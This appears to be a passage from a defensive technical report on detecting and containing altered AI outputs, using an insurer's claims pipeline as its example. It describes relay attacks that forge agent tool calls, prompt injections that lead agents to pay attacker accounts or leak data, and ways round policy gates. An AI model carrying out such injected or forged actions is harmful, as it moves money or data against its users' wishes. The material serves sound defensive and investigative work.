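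Attesting every step is a stronger option. The insurer would run the privacy filter and the letterhead step in enclaves and accept a letter only if both had the approved measurements. Replacing the filter's code would change its measurement, so the insurer would reject the letter. Three details decide whether this works:

- The measurement has to cover configuration files as well as code, including any that the enclave loads later.
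- Each step has to verify the one before it. Otherwise, an unattested program between two attested ones could edit the letter.
- Someone has to review each step's code. As Xie and colleagues point out, when attested code changes content, attestation and any signature on the result prove only that this code ran.

Reviewing a filter is also harder than reviewing a relay that only forwards, such as AEGIS, where any change to the text is a fault. The privacy filter's reviewer has to decide whether the insurer wants each change the code can make.

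### A signed record of every change

A third option is to leave the steps in place and have each one sign a record of its input and output. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a format for these records that existing model services could add to their responses without changing the rest of the response.

Let y₀ be the provider's letter, y₁ the letter after the privacy filter and y₂ the letter with its letterhead. The signed records are:

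| Signer | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Provider | H(y₀) |
| Privacy filter | H(y₀) → H(y₁) |
| Letterhead step | H(y₁) → H(y₂) |
| Last service on the path | H(y₂), together with the records above |

Each record also contains a hash of the request, so nobody can attach the record to a different request. The recipient hashes the letter it received and checks that the result matches H(y₂), the last hash in the chain. It then follows the records back to the provider, checking that each one starts with the hash that the previous one ended with. The recipient never needs the earlier versions, y₀ and y₁, so the masked names stay private.

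If an unlisted program edits the letter between the filter and the letterhead step, the letterhead step receives a text whose hash isn't H(y₁), and the chain breaks. But if an attacker replaces the filter and can use its signing key, the replaced filter can turn y₀ into an altered letter y₁′ and sign H(y₀) → H(y₁′). The chain then stays intact because every later record follows correctly from H(y₁′). Guan states that AEX doesn't prove that an accepted change was correct and can't help if a trusted signer is malicious.

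The record is still useful because it shows which step made each change and what that step started with. If the insurer has kept y₀, it can run a trusted copy of the filter on y₀ and compare the result's hash with the one in the filter's record. The insurer could also combine the chain with attestation by creating the filter's key inside an enclave and accepting only keys tied to the approved measurement. A replaced filter would then have no accepted key to sign with.

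Recipients need a list of signers they trust. AEX lets a signer publish its public key at a standard web address, but an attacker can publish a key too. Guan therefore requires the recipient to decide separately which signers to accept.

Streamed answers need extra care. AEX gives each piece of a stream its own hash, Hᵢ, which covers the piece's position as well as its content, and links the pieces by

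chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

where ‖ means joining two values and chain₀ comes from the request. Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes the final value. A provider can sign intermediate values of its own stream, so the recipient can trust the part that has already arrived. Once a later step changes the text, those intermediate signatures no longer apply, and the recipient has to wait for the end. The insurer's staff could read a letter as it appears, but the payment software should wait for the final signature.

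Hashes can also reveal information. If a signed output contains only "approve" or "reject", anyone who sees its hash can learn the decision by hashing both words and checking which one matches. Guan warns about this for any predictable content and suggests adding a random value to requests to make their hashes harder to guess. The insurer would need to protect its decisions similarly, for example by adding a secret random value to each output before hashing it.

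So far, AEX exists only as a prototype. Guan tested it on one computer with a simulated provider. All 100 timed runs passed verification, and the median checking time was about 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario. The tests show that the format can work, but not that different companies' software would produce matching records.

### A signed record of the route

The gateway can also mislead a customer about where an answer came from. In *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026), the customer sets rules for the route in advance. For example, a request must start with provider A and may go to provider B only if A times out. The rules also specify the permitted addresses, the maximum number of attempts and the prices.

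A gateway program in an enclave enforces these rules. When the answer ends, the program signs a record of every attempt, the reported token usage, the charge and a hash of the complete answer. The customer's software then checks the record against the rules. In one test, Wang and Tian removed the failed first attempt from a record so that a fallback appeared to be the only attempt, and the check rejected the altered record.

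This record doesn't list changes to the text. Its hash covers the answer that leaves the enclave, not the one the provider sent. If the program in the enclave altered an answer, the hash would match the altered version, as in the example of signing after the last step. The customer can guard against this by accepting only a measurement whose code someone has reviewed.

In a test on one computer without an enclave, the full process raised the 95th-percentile response time by 0.442 milliseconds compared with an ordinary gateway. Wang and Tian also completed 30 live requests through Amazon's enclave service. Because each request had only one permitted route, they tested fallbacks only with simulated providers.

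The different ways of signing and attesting respond differently when someone replaces the insurer's privacy filter:

| Approach | What a valid check shows | Result if someone replaces the filter | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider signs the raw output | The provider sent exactly this text | The check fails, but it also fails with the honest filter | The provider's cooperation |
| Signature after the last step | Nobody changed the text after signing | The check passes | One signing service |
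| Attestation of each step | The approved code ran | The check fails, unless the malicious code was itself approved | An enclave for each step and a review of each release |
| AEX record of each change | Which trusted signers changed the text, and in what order | The check passes if the replacement can use the filter's key | Signing keys for the provider and every step |

### What providers offer today

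None of the four large vendors surveyed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) offers a certificate that lets a recipient verify a complete output. The survey, from September 2026, covers Amazon's Bedrock service, Anthropic, Google's Vertex AI and OpenAI.

Anthropic and Google sign some of what their models return. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning, and Google's signatures for Gemini 3 also apply to the parts of an answer that contain tool calls. The client sends these signatures back with its next request so that the vendor's own service can check them. Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that tool calls have the right structure but doesn't sign them, and Amazon keeps audit logs but doesn't sign individual calls.

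Ansari rates tool-call signing as deployable now, based on the Anthropic and Google features. That is fair of the technology, but these signatures don't give the recipient what sign-c would. The vendor checks them when the next request arrives, and by then an agent may already have carried out an altered call. A relay could also restore the original call before forwarding that request. Ansari acknowledges that signatures outsiders could verify would need further specification.

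A post on OpenAI's community forum, *Feature Request*, asks OpenAI and Anthropic to sign every reply so that relays can't alter it. The blogger meawoppl (2026) argues that the major AI companies could do this immediately, since they already authenticate every request. The sign-c measurements show that adding a signature adds little overhead. Agreeing on a standard form that survives every relay's reformatting is probably harder.

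Several smaller services already provide signed or attested answers:

- Phala runs an attested gateway that issues a signed receipt with hashes of the exact request and response. Ordinary client software ignores the receipt, so customers have to install Phala's verification software. The receipt is only the gateway's own statement about the model service behind it. Independent evidence about that service is available separately, but its coverage varies by provider.
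- OpenGradient signs answers inside an enclave, and OpenGradient's *Verify Attestation* page lets a customer check an answer against its signature in a browser.
- EigenLabs signs the model's name, the prompt and the whole output with its own key, according to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*. This shows that the text hasn't changed since EigenLabs signed it.

Receipts also have practical limits. *TEE Verification*, a guide from NanoGPT, which resells access to models in enclaves, warns that customers can't verify a stream that breaks off early. In NanoGPT's tests, receipts from one supplier, RedPill, were gone within a day, so a customer who might need one for a later investigation has to save it immediately. The guide also cautions that NanoGPT customers' text may pass unencrypted through gateways outside the enclave. A replaced step in one of those gateways could alter an answer even if the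 model runs in an enclave.

No common format for such proof exists yet. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft that an individual submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes a portable receipt that an enclave would sign, linking a model's identity to hashes of the request and response. *AIRP Provenance Seal and Register* (Flores, 2026), another individual draft, starts from the same problem, that recipients cannot establish which model produced an answer.

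None of the four large vendors currently provides signed tool calls that the insurer's own software could check. To keep a fallback for payments, the insurer could replace the outside relay with an attested one like AEGIS, if it can find or run such a service and someone reviews the code. The privacy filter and letterhead step would still need their own checks, because they change the letter after it leaves the relay.

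## Limiting what an altered output can cause

File checks depend on careful review, while signatures and attestation need support from a provider or a relay. A recipient should therefore assume that some altered outputs will arrive. The harm they do depends largely on which actions the recipient allows them to cause.

### Ranking outputs by consequence

The insurer uses three kinds of output, which leave different amounts of time to catch a mistake:

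| Output | What acts on it | Chance to stop it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft letter | A member of staff, then the customer | Staff read it before sending | A customer gives up a valid claim |
| "Approve" or "reject" | The payment system | Until the next payment run | A wrongful rejection or a fraudulent payment |
| Tool call that sets a payment | The agent program, at once | None | Money leaves and may not come back |

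*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) classifies an agent's actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage a wrong one would do. The agent program always blocks dangerous actions, runs low-risk ones automatically and sends the rest to a person. *LogJack* (2026), which covers attacks on agents that debug cloud systems, describes a concrete version in which the agent can read without approval and make changes with a person's consent, but can't run shell commands or change access rights. An agent with only read-only tools can't change anything, whatever instructions it receives.

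The insurer can also make an action less dangerous by delaying it. If payments go to the bank only in the evening, the tool call just requests a payment, and staff can cancel it before then.

### Strict formats and value ranges

A format check rejects an output with missing fields, extra fields or values of the wrong type. A range check rejects values outside set limits, such as a negative payment amount. Both checks need few resources and catch software faults as well as clumsy tampering, but an attacker who knows the rules can stay within them. The relay in Luo and colleagues' experiments sent only correctly formatted tool calls.

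If the insurer allows payments of up to €10,000, a payment changed from €1,800 to €8,100 passes. A check against the claim's records is stricter because it can refuse any payment above the €1,800 on the repair invoice, though an attacker could still reduce the payment.

A range check can't help the claims classifier, because the replaced threshold step swaps "approve" and "reject", the two values the payment system accepts.

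### Three defences tested against relay attacks

Liu and colleagues, who found the nine relays that injected code, also tested three defences that a customer can run on its own machines. The first is a policy gate, which blocks shell commands that download from unlisted websites or install unlisted packages. The second is anomaly screening, which scores each tool call on features such as risky shell patterns. The third is an append-only log. Crosley gives the results from the full paper:

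| Defence | Rewritten command | Swapped package name | Change made under a trigger condition | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Append-only log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None, as it raises no alarms |

The researchers generated all the test data with their own scripts, so these aren't detection rates for live relays. They tested the gate on 1,000 harmless commands and 500 samples of each of the first two attacks. All of the gate's false alarms were downloads from mirror sites that the researchers hadn't put on the list.

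The gate lost its perfect score when the attacker knew about it. Every sample got through when the attacker put the malicious file on a permitted website, or placed a script on the machine beforehand for a harmless-looking command to run. Liu and colleagues still rate the gate the strongest control that customers can deploy immediately. They didn't test it on triggered attacks, but it checks every command before execution, so waiting for a trigger shouldn't help an attacker get a forbidden command through.

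Screening is harder to use because altered calls are rare. If an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and a relay alters one, screening raises about 670 false alarms and may still miss the altered call. At a stricter setting with a 1% false-alarm rate, screening flagged only 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages. Liu and colleagues suggest using screening to decide which calls to review first.

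The log records each request and response, the relay's address and a hash of the response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It doesn't block anything, but after an incident investigators can use it to identify which sessions went through a bad relay. It contains only the responses the relay delivered, not the model's original outputs.

### What a list of permitted actions misses

Fu and colleagues got much worse results from a similar list of websites and packages, which stopped fewer than half of their malicious calls. Some of those calls edited code to add faults, and such edits need not mention a website or package. Between 29.7% and 43.9% of the actions the list blocked were harmless. Luo and colleagues applied a policy engine to their altered programs, and it flagged none of them because editing source files is what a coding agent is supposed to do.

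A list works better when the forbidden result is easy to state. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a gate that checks tool calls against rules derived from written policies. In banking tests, hidden instructions led the agent to attempt a call with the attacker's account or credential in 183 cases, and the gate blocked all of them. These were prompt injections, but a gate that checks only the call should also block the same call if it came from a relay. The gate didn't stop every payment that an injection caused. For instance, a rule against unknown recipients would allow a wrong payment to a known one.

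Some details decide whether such a gate works in practice:

- It should list what the agent may do, not what it may not. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes an automated search for ways around 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub. Depending on the kind of bypass, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile.
- It should cover packages as well as websites. Crosley points out that Liu and colleagues describe their gate in one place as checking only websites, and such a gate would miss a misspelled package name on the usual package index.
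- It has to block the action when the gate itself fails. In Claude Code, a checking program that crashes or runs out of time doesn't stop the tool call, and a mistyped file path disables the check without any warning.
- It should enforce the request's own restrictions. Four of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested returned tool calls after the request had barred them, so the receiving program should discard such calls itself.

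### Approval by a person

Mistakes in some permitted actions can still do serious harm, and the usual safeguard is to ask someone first. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how well this works. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy raw invoice data into report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

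Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four approval screens:

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
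| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The benefit of stating the combined effect is uncertain. The adjusted estimate is a 7.9 percentage point improvement over the full log, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration.

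These volunteers made a dozen decisions in about 20 minutes, and refusing was correct for half of them. An employee who approves hundreds of payments, nearly all of them correct, would probably be less attentive. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 in which the user had switched on automatic approval. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote their own permission rules, but agents still carried out 148 actions that went beyond the task, 133 of which users had approved when asked.

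According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity identify this approval fatigue as a core weakness, and Microsoft argues that people should review only high-impact or uncertain actions. The insurer could, for example, ask staff to review only payments that exceed €5,000 or don't match the invoice.

The approval screen also has to get its facts from a source the attacker can't edit. In a demonstration, Obsidian Security defeated an automatic safety check by rewriting the context the check received, and the same trick would work on a person. The insurer's screen should take the invoice amount from the claims database, not from the assistant's explanation, and show it beside the proposed payment. The approval should cover only that exact payment, so that a later component can't change €1,800 to €8,100 after someone has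 approved it.

### A second answer by a separate path

A more reliable control for the claims classifier is to run a recomputation check on every claim before any payment. The model server also sends its raw score directly to the payment system by a second path. The payment system calculates its own decision from that score and acts only if it matches the delivered decision.

Three claims with the same raw score show the difference from a range check:

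| Claim | Raw score | Delivered decision | Range check | Second path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an ordinary garage | 0.80 | approve | Pass | approve | Insurer pays |
| From the targeted garage | 0.80 | reject | Pass | approve | Staff review it |
| With a software fault | 0.80 | (empty) | Fail | approve | Staff review it |

The second path stops all 20 claims that the attacker flips each day, all of which pass the range check. In an unaltered pipeline the two paths never disagree, because they do the same arithmetic on the same score.

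Like any recomputation check, this one offers no protection if the two paths share a component that the attacker can replace, such as a calibration file or a Python package, or if one stolen deployment account can change both paths.

The insurer could instead run each claim through a second, independently trained model, which would also catch some of the first model's own mistakes. But if the two models' decisions normally match on 97% of claims, they would differ on about 6,000 of the 200,000 claims a day, and staff would have to find the 19 or so altered decisions among them. A second model makes more sense for a small number of very large claims.

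Language model outputs are harder to compare because two good answers can use different words. For the claims assistant, the insurer can ignore the wording and compare only the claim number and the amount, which a simple program can calculate from the invoice and the policy's deductible. That doesn't work for code, because two correct fixes may have no lines in common.

For code, the directly connected reviewers that Fu and colleagues tested are a weaker substitute. Harmless actions made up 9.0% to 14.3% of what DeepSeek-V4-Flash blocked and 41.0% to 53.2% of what Kimi-2.7 Code blocked. The relay can't change the verdict of a reviewer on a separate path, but that verdict is still a guess about whether the model wrote a plausible edit.

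### Defences designed for prompt injection

Many agents already have defences against malicious instructions in the material they read. Luo and colleagues tested four such defences against a relay that altered answers, using the AgentDojo tasks and Claude Opus 4.6. Delimiter marks outside material so the model can recognise it as data. Sandwich repeats the user's request after that material. Known-answer detection (KAD) tests whether the model still follows a known instruction. CaMeL separates the part of the agent that plans actions from the part that reads untrusted text.

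| Defence | Attack success, all tasks | Attack success, banking tasks | Users' own tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 81.2% | 87.2% (without an attack) |
| Delimiter | 52.9% | 79.9% | 71.9% |
| Sandwich | 52.0% | 81.2% | 69.1% |
| KAD | 45.6% | 77.1% | 48.3% |
| CaMeL | 50.1% | 75.8% | 37.9% |

The averages overstate how useful the defences would be to the insurer. On the banking tasks, which most resemble the insurer's payments, no defence reduced the attack's success rate by more than 5.4 percentage points. CaMeL at first cut the average success rate to 14.5%, but the rate rose to 50.1% when the relay put its action into the program code that CaMeL runs. With CaMeL, the agent completed none of the users' travel tasks.

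Luo and colleagues explain these results by noting that the defences check for harmful or suspicious content, but a tool call that pays €8,100 looks just like one the model could have written. Help Net Security similarly notes that none of the defences Liu and colleagues tested confirms that a tool call matches the model's own. A second approach avoids this problem by giving the recipient something to compare the output with.

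### Controls that need nobody else's cooperation

Signing tool calls at the source, as sign-c does, would verify where a call came from, but the insurer can't make a provider adopt it. The insurer can install a policy gate, an invoice check and a payment delay this week. These controls also limit harm from prompt injections and the model's own mistakes, which signing would not stop.

Luo and colleagues suggest that customers could also monitor token usage. A relay that has the model rewrite its text around a forged tool call must make an extra model call, which roughly doubles the tokens used for that answer. Customers would need the provider's own usage record to see this, because the relay can change the figures it passes on.

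Xie and colleagues point out that no check on incoming answers protects the passwords and keys in outgoing requests. The insurer should therefore keep bank credentials out of the assistant's prompts and files, and let a separate payment program hold them. That program can also enforce a daily limit on automatic payments. With a limit of €20,000, an attacker who got past every other control could take at most that much a day through automatic payments.

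## Investigating a suspected replacement

Payment limits and second paths contain the damage, but the insurer still has to find out what altered an output. The first sign might be a mismatch in a recomputation check, a public warning about an installed package, or a complaint. Suppose a customer of the targeted garage disputes a rejection, and the claim's stored raw score is 0.80, which should have led to approval.

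The cause could be an attack or an ordinary software fault. The insurer should collect evidence as if it were an attack, because an attacker may remove the replacement step and its traces at any time.

### Preserve the evidence before restarting anything

Restarting the service after a wrong answer erases the memory of the running processes. The code in memory may differ from the files on disk, and a trigger condition that counts requests may store its count there.

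NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) asks organisations to balance quick recovery against thorough investigation. It also warns that delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous. The insurer can avoid most of the conflict between recovery and investigation by pausing automatic payments, sending new claims to a clean server, and keeping the suspect server running but cut off from the network.

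On Kubernetes, staff can copy a running container together with its memory. According to the Kubernetes documentation (2022), the container can't detect the copying, and investigators can restore the copy in a sandbox as often as they like. *Kubelet Checkpoint API* states that the feature has been on by default since version 1.30. The copy typically contains everything in the container's memory, which may include passwords and customer data, so it needs strict protection.

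The insurer should then copy:

- the configuration, container images and installed packages, including any guardrail code in the gateway's database
- the logs of the servers, the gateway, the image registry and the deployment system, after switching off automatic deletion
- the outputs that the payment system and other recipients actually received

Staff should hash each copy, record who made it and when, and store it where the suspect accounts have no write access. The attacker in LiteLLM's October incident deleted the build logs, so logs already stored in a second place are especially valuable.

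Specialised tools can help analyse the memory copy. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) describes ZEN, which recovers an AI system's code from memory and compares it with known public models. In an example using a drone's vision system, ZEN recovered 59,054 functions and linked 342 of them to the model. It identified the model as a version of YOLOv5 with three changed functions, eight added functions and nine added classes. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) tested an older tool from the same group on 30 models. That tool recovered the models' weights and structure but not their code.

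ZEN needs an untampered copy of memory and a Python-based system. It also selects code by its connection to the model's layers, so a separate threshold script might be among the 59,054 functions but not the 342 it selects. Hardware memory encryption can block such analysis. An insurer that runs its post-processing steps in enclaves therefore gains attestation but may lose the ability to examine their memory after an incident.

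### Find the step that introduced the difference

For the one disputed claim, the investigator compares the data passed between each pair of adjacent steps with what trusted copies of the steps produce. In this example, the output path has five steps: calibration, threshold, label lookup, a step that writes the payment message, and a service that delivers it.

| Boundary | Trusted copies give | Recorded value |
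|---|---|---|
| After the model | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After calibration | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| After the threshold | 1 | 0 |
| After the label lookup | approve | reject |
| In the payment message | approve | reject |
| At the payment system | approve | reject |

The values match at the start of the path and differ at the end, so the investigator checks a boundary near the middle. After the threshold step, the trusted value is 1 and the recorded value is 0, so either calibration or the threshold step introduced the difference. The values match after calibration, so it was the threshold step.

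Repeatedly halving the path takes at most three comparisons for five steps and six for 40. If every boundary has records and the steps take little compute, the investigator can check every boundary instead. Halving saves more work when each comparison requires restoring a container or rerunning a large model.

The investigator should still run a trusted copy of every other step on that step's recorded input, because an attacker may have replaced more than one step. Here the label lookup received 0 and correctly returned "reject". Its output differs from the trusted result only because its input was wrong.

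If nobody recorded the intermediate values, the investigator can replay the claim in the restored container and read them there. The replay needs the original customer identifier, date and time, because the trigger condition may depend on them. A replay that returns "approve" doesn't rule out a replaced step in the container, since the condition may depend on something the sandbox lacks, such as a file on an outside server.

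### Compare the step with its approved copy

The investigator now compares the threshold step with the version that the insurer approved, both on disk and in memory:

| File on disk | Code in memory | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Differs | Same as the file on disk | Someone replaced the file, or an engineer made an urgent fix without approval |
| Matches | Differs | Another package or a memory attack changed the code after it loaded, or someone put the original file back |
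| Matches | Matches | The approved version contains a fault or a malicious rule, or the step read a wrong data file |

If the code differs, reading it will often reveal the trigger condition. If the code is hard to read, the investigator can replay the claim, changing one field each time. If changing only the garage code switches the decision from "reject" to "approve", the trigger condition depends on the garage code, though it may depend on other fields too.

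### Trace who changed it and when

File timestamps are weak evidence of when a change happened, because an attacker who controls the server can usually set them. Stored outputs are better evidence. Suppose the insurer runs a recomputation check on all its past claims and the first mismatch is in a claim from 9 June, while a backup from 2 June still contains the approved threshold file. The replacement probably happened between those dates. It could have happened several days before the first mismatch, because the replacement step changes no outputs until its trigger condition is met.

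The investigator then looks for deployments, logins and package installations in that week. Installations of a known malicious package can be checked against the publisher's timeline. According to Dholakia and Jaff's timeline, the malicious March LiteLLM packages were on PyPI for only about 40 minutes, so a later installation suggests that a company's own package mirror had kept a copy.

An account name in the deployment log shows which credential was used, but someone may have stolen that credential. The investigator should ask the account's owner about the change and examine everything else the account did. NIST advises checking potential targets beyond the known ones, since an attacker could otherwise remain on them unnoticed.

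### Faults that behave like trigger conditions

Ordinary faults can also alter a small share of outputs under specific conditions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

| Fault | When it altered answers | Share of requests | Start and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | When a request went to servers meant for very long prompts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August; corrected routing from 4 September |
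| Wrong token probabilities | On servers with Google's TPU chips, for three models | Not published | 25 August; reversed on 2 September |
| Sampler error | At certain batch sizes and model configurations | Not published | Late August; reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing error harmed some people far more than others, because follow-up requests usually went to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users active in the period had at least one misrouted message. From outside, such uneven harm could look like an attack on selected customers.

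The wrong token probabilities caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters mentioned earlier. The sampler error was harder to find. A fast method for selecting the most likely tokens sometimes omitted the top one, and an older workaround had hidden the problem until Anthropic removed it. The error also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. A problem that disappears under observation is therefore not proof of malice.

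Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations were noisy and had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Symptoms also differed between platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to see. The insurer should decide before an incident who may read stored claims and outputs, and under what conditions.

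The insurer's attacker affects 1 in 10,000 requests. The routing error initially affected 80 times that share, and correcting it still took a month. Complaints and general quality tests would be even less reliable for finding a replacement that triggers so rarely.

A fault in 2026 resembled a trigger condition even more closely. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that a change on 26 March was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn of that session, which made the model forgetful and repetitive.

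The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Another change hid the fault in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later repeated the code review with access to all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the fault, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Users' own records can give outsiders evidence beyond general impressions. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 stored Claude Code sessions with 234,760 tool calls and found a shift from researching code before editing it to editing sooner. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in that analysis, and the fault overlapped with a lower default setting for reasoning effort from 4 March to 7 April.

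### When another user's request corrupts an answer

A server that handles many requests at once can mix up their data. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes GRIEF, a tool the researchers used to search for such faults in vLLM and SGLang, two open-source engines for language models. GRIEF sends overlapping requests, varies their timing and content, and looks for crashes, delays and changed answers.

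The May paper reports 15 vulnerabilities. Seven of them involved corrupted data or failed separation between users, and developers confirmed all seven. According to Brachfeld (2026) of the University of Maryland, the total was 16 by July, developers had confirmed ten, and four of the 16 had identifiers in the public CVE list.

One fault affected the cache of intermediate results that the engine keeps for each request. With certain timing, a request could reuse old data from someone else's request. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems ten times in each of three settings: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request that set off the fault. In one problem, the correct total was 87 baby outfits. The model answered 87 every time when run alone and 63 every time with the fault, because it left out the first 24 outfits. The wrong answer was fluent and correctly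 formatted, and the server reported no error.

An attacker could trigger this fault with a valid request, but the experiments don't show that the attacker could control what the wrong answer says. Three unrelated triggering prompts produced identical corrupted text. Brachfeld also reports a different kind of failure, in which one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session.

When a corrupted cache causes the errors, no one has replaced a component, so comparing files would find nothing. Recomputing the later steps would also show no mismatch, because the raw output is already wrong when it reaches them. The investigator has to rerun the model alone on the recorded request, then repeat the test with other requests in progress. Brachfeld notes that people often blame such errors on the model.

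### Ordinary numerical variation

Rounding can also change a language model's answer. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers among 1,000 responses to one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued towards "Queens, New York" and eight towards "New York City".

When the researchers made the server add numbers in the same order however many requests it was handling, all 1,000 answers were identical. This made the server slower. In a separate test, an improved version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 answers, compared with 26 seconds normally. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that rounding can change the chosen token when the two highest scores are close.

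This suggests a test, which Zhao and colleagues use to separate rounding from real faults. They replay the request at a temperature of zero and find the first token at which the replay differs from the original answer. Let y be the original token, y′ the replayed one, and L the logarithm of a token's probability in the replay. They calculate

Δ = L(y′) − L(y)

If y is among the most likely tokens and Δ is below a set limit, they attribute the difference to rounding. For example, if the replay gives "approve" a probability of 50.2% and "reject" 49.8%, Δ is about 0.008, and rounding could have changed the word. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, Δ is about 4.6, so the difference needs another explanation.

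The test can miss an attacker who changes a word only when two choices are almost equally likely. Replaying the request many times under different loads may help, because rounding differences should lead the model to choose each word some of the time. A series of near-ties that always go against the same customer would still be suspicious. To replay answers generated at a higher temperature, the investigator also needs the original random seed.

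The hardware used for a replay can also affect the output. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the type or number of GPUs, or the batch size, could change an answer's length by up to 9,000 tokens. Using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones nearly removed the variation. The investigator can use 32-bit numbers to make replays agree with each other, but the original 16-bit answer may still differ from them.

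Rounding can't explain the insurer's disputed claim, because its score of 0.62 is too far from the cut-off.

### Decide whether it was an attack

The location of the difference narrows the possible explanations, though none of these signs is conclusive:

| Explanation | Where the difference first appears | Component compared with its approved copy | Typical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced step | At that step | Differs, unless someone approved the malicious version | A customer, garage, amount or date |
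| Software fault | At any step, or in the raw output | Usually matches | A batch size, server type or idle time |
| Mixed-up requests | Usually in the raw output | Matches | Which other requests were in progress |
| Numerical variation | At a token with a close alternative | Matches | Server load or type of processor |

A condition with a business meaning and no technical purpose is strong evidence of an attack, but an accidental fault can also depend on a business field. If the garage's code is "12E4" and a software library reads it as the number 120,000, the lookup would fail and every claim from that garage might be rejected. The investigator can test this explanation by trying other codes with the same pattern.

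The investigator should ask who gained from the altered outputs, whether someone deleted logs, and whether the change matches an approved release. Unauthorised code that names one garage, together with deleted deployment logs, would be hard to explain as an accident, but an unapproved change to the cut-off for all claims could easily be a hurried engineer's mistake.

### Recover the service and correct its past outputs

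The attacker may have left another way in, so deleting the replaced file isn't enough. NIST recommends checking backups before using them, fixing the root cause, and verifying restored systems before they go back into service. For the insurer, this means building new servers from reviewed source code and approved images. A backup from after 2 June might contain the replaced threshold step. NIST says the hardware may also need to be replaced when a sophisticated attacker's methods remain partly unknown.

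Treating a copy of outside software as clean requires independent evidence. After the March compromise, LiteLLM published hashes of the versions it had audited and released a new version from a rebuilt pipeline. After the October compromise, *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026) declared all versions before 1.107.0 safe from that incident. Older versions can still contain flaws that LiteLLM fixed earlier in the year, so the insurer should check both lists before choosing a version.

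The insurer must also replace every credential that the compromised process could read. On a LiteLLM gateway, these include the keys for model providers, even if they are encrypted in the database, because an attacker on the server can also get the decryption key, according to Obsidian Security. Staff should revoke exposed credentials immediately and put the new ones only on rebuilt servers. Delay can increase the damage. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (eSecurity Planet, August 2026) reported that the March attack might also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines.

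Next, the insurer corrects past decisions. If the attacker altered the decisions on 20 claims a day from 9 June until the insurer stopped the attack on 31 August, the recomputation check finds 1,660 altered decisions over 83 full days. Recomputing restores the model's own decisions, but at its usual accuracy of 95%, about 83 of them would still be wrong, so staff should review all 1,660.

The altered decisions may have affected other systems. If the insurer used them to update its calibration table or train a new model, it has to correct the data and repeat the update or training. Otherwise, the rebuilt service could keep treating the garage's customers unfairly even without the replaced step.

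Finally, the insurer has to tell the people who acted on the altered outputs. Customers need to know that they can still claim, and payment staff need a list of transactions to correct. Contracts and laws may also require the insurer to notify business partners and regulators. The first notice should separate confirmed facts from suspicions, since early findings can change. Within two days, for example, LiteLLM had to correct its first statements about the October attack.

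### If nobody kept the raw outputs

The missing raw outputs limit what the insurer can establish, but other records can replace some of them:

| What the insurer still has | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Raw scores and delivered decisions | Which decisions differ from the approved result |
| Full claims, the exact model and delivered decisions | Nearly the same, by rerunning the model, except for scores very close to the cut-off |
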